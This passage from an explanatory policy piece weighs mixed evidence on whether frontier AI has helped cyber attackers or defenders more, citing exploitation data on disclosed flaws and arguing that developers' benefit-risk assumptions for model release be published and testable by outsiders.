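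There is still little evidence to use in such calculations. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) found that people had used AI more for attack than for defence, while CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that AI had helped defenders on balance. Both appeared before Mythos Preview. In Mosk's newer data, the share of the Glasswing companies' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. This was because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody attacked, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. Some of the unexploited flaws might have led to attacks later, but no one can yet say how many.

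Because estimates of benefits and risks are so uncertain, a developer that wants to release a model could choose assumptions that make the benefits look larger than the risks. Publishing the assumptions and letting outside testers change them would make that harder. Until the estimates improve, the benefit to defenders is a better guide to what should happen after a trigger fires, such as who gets early access, than to whether it should fire.
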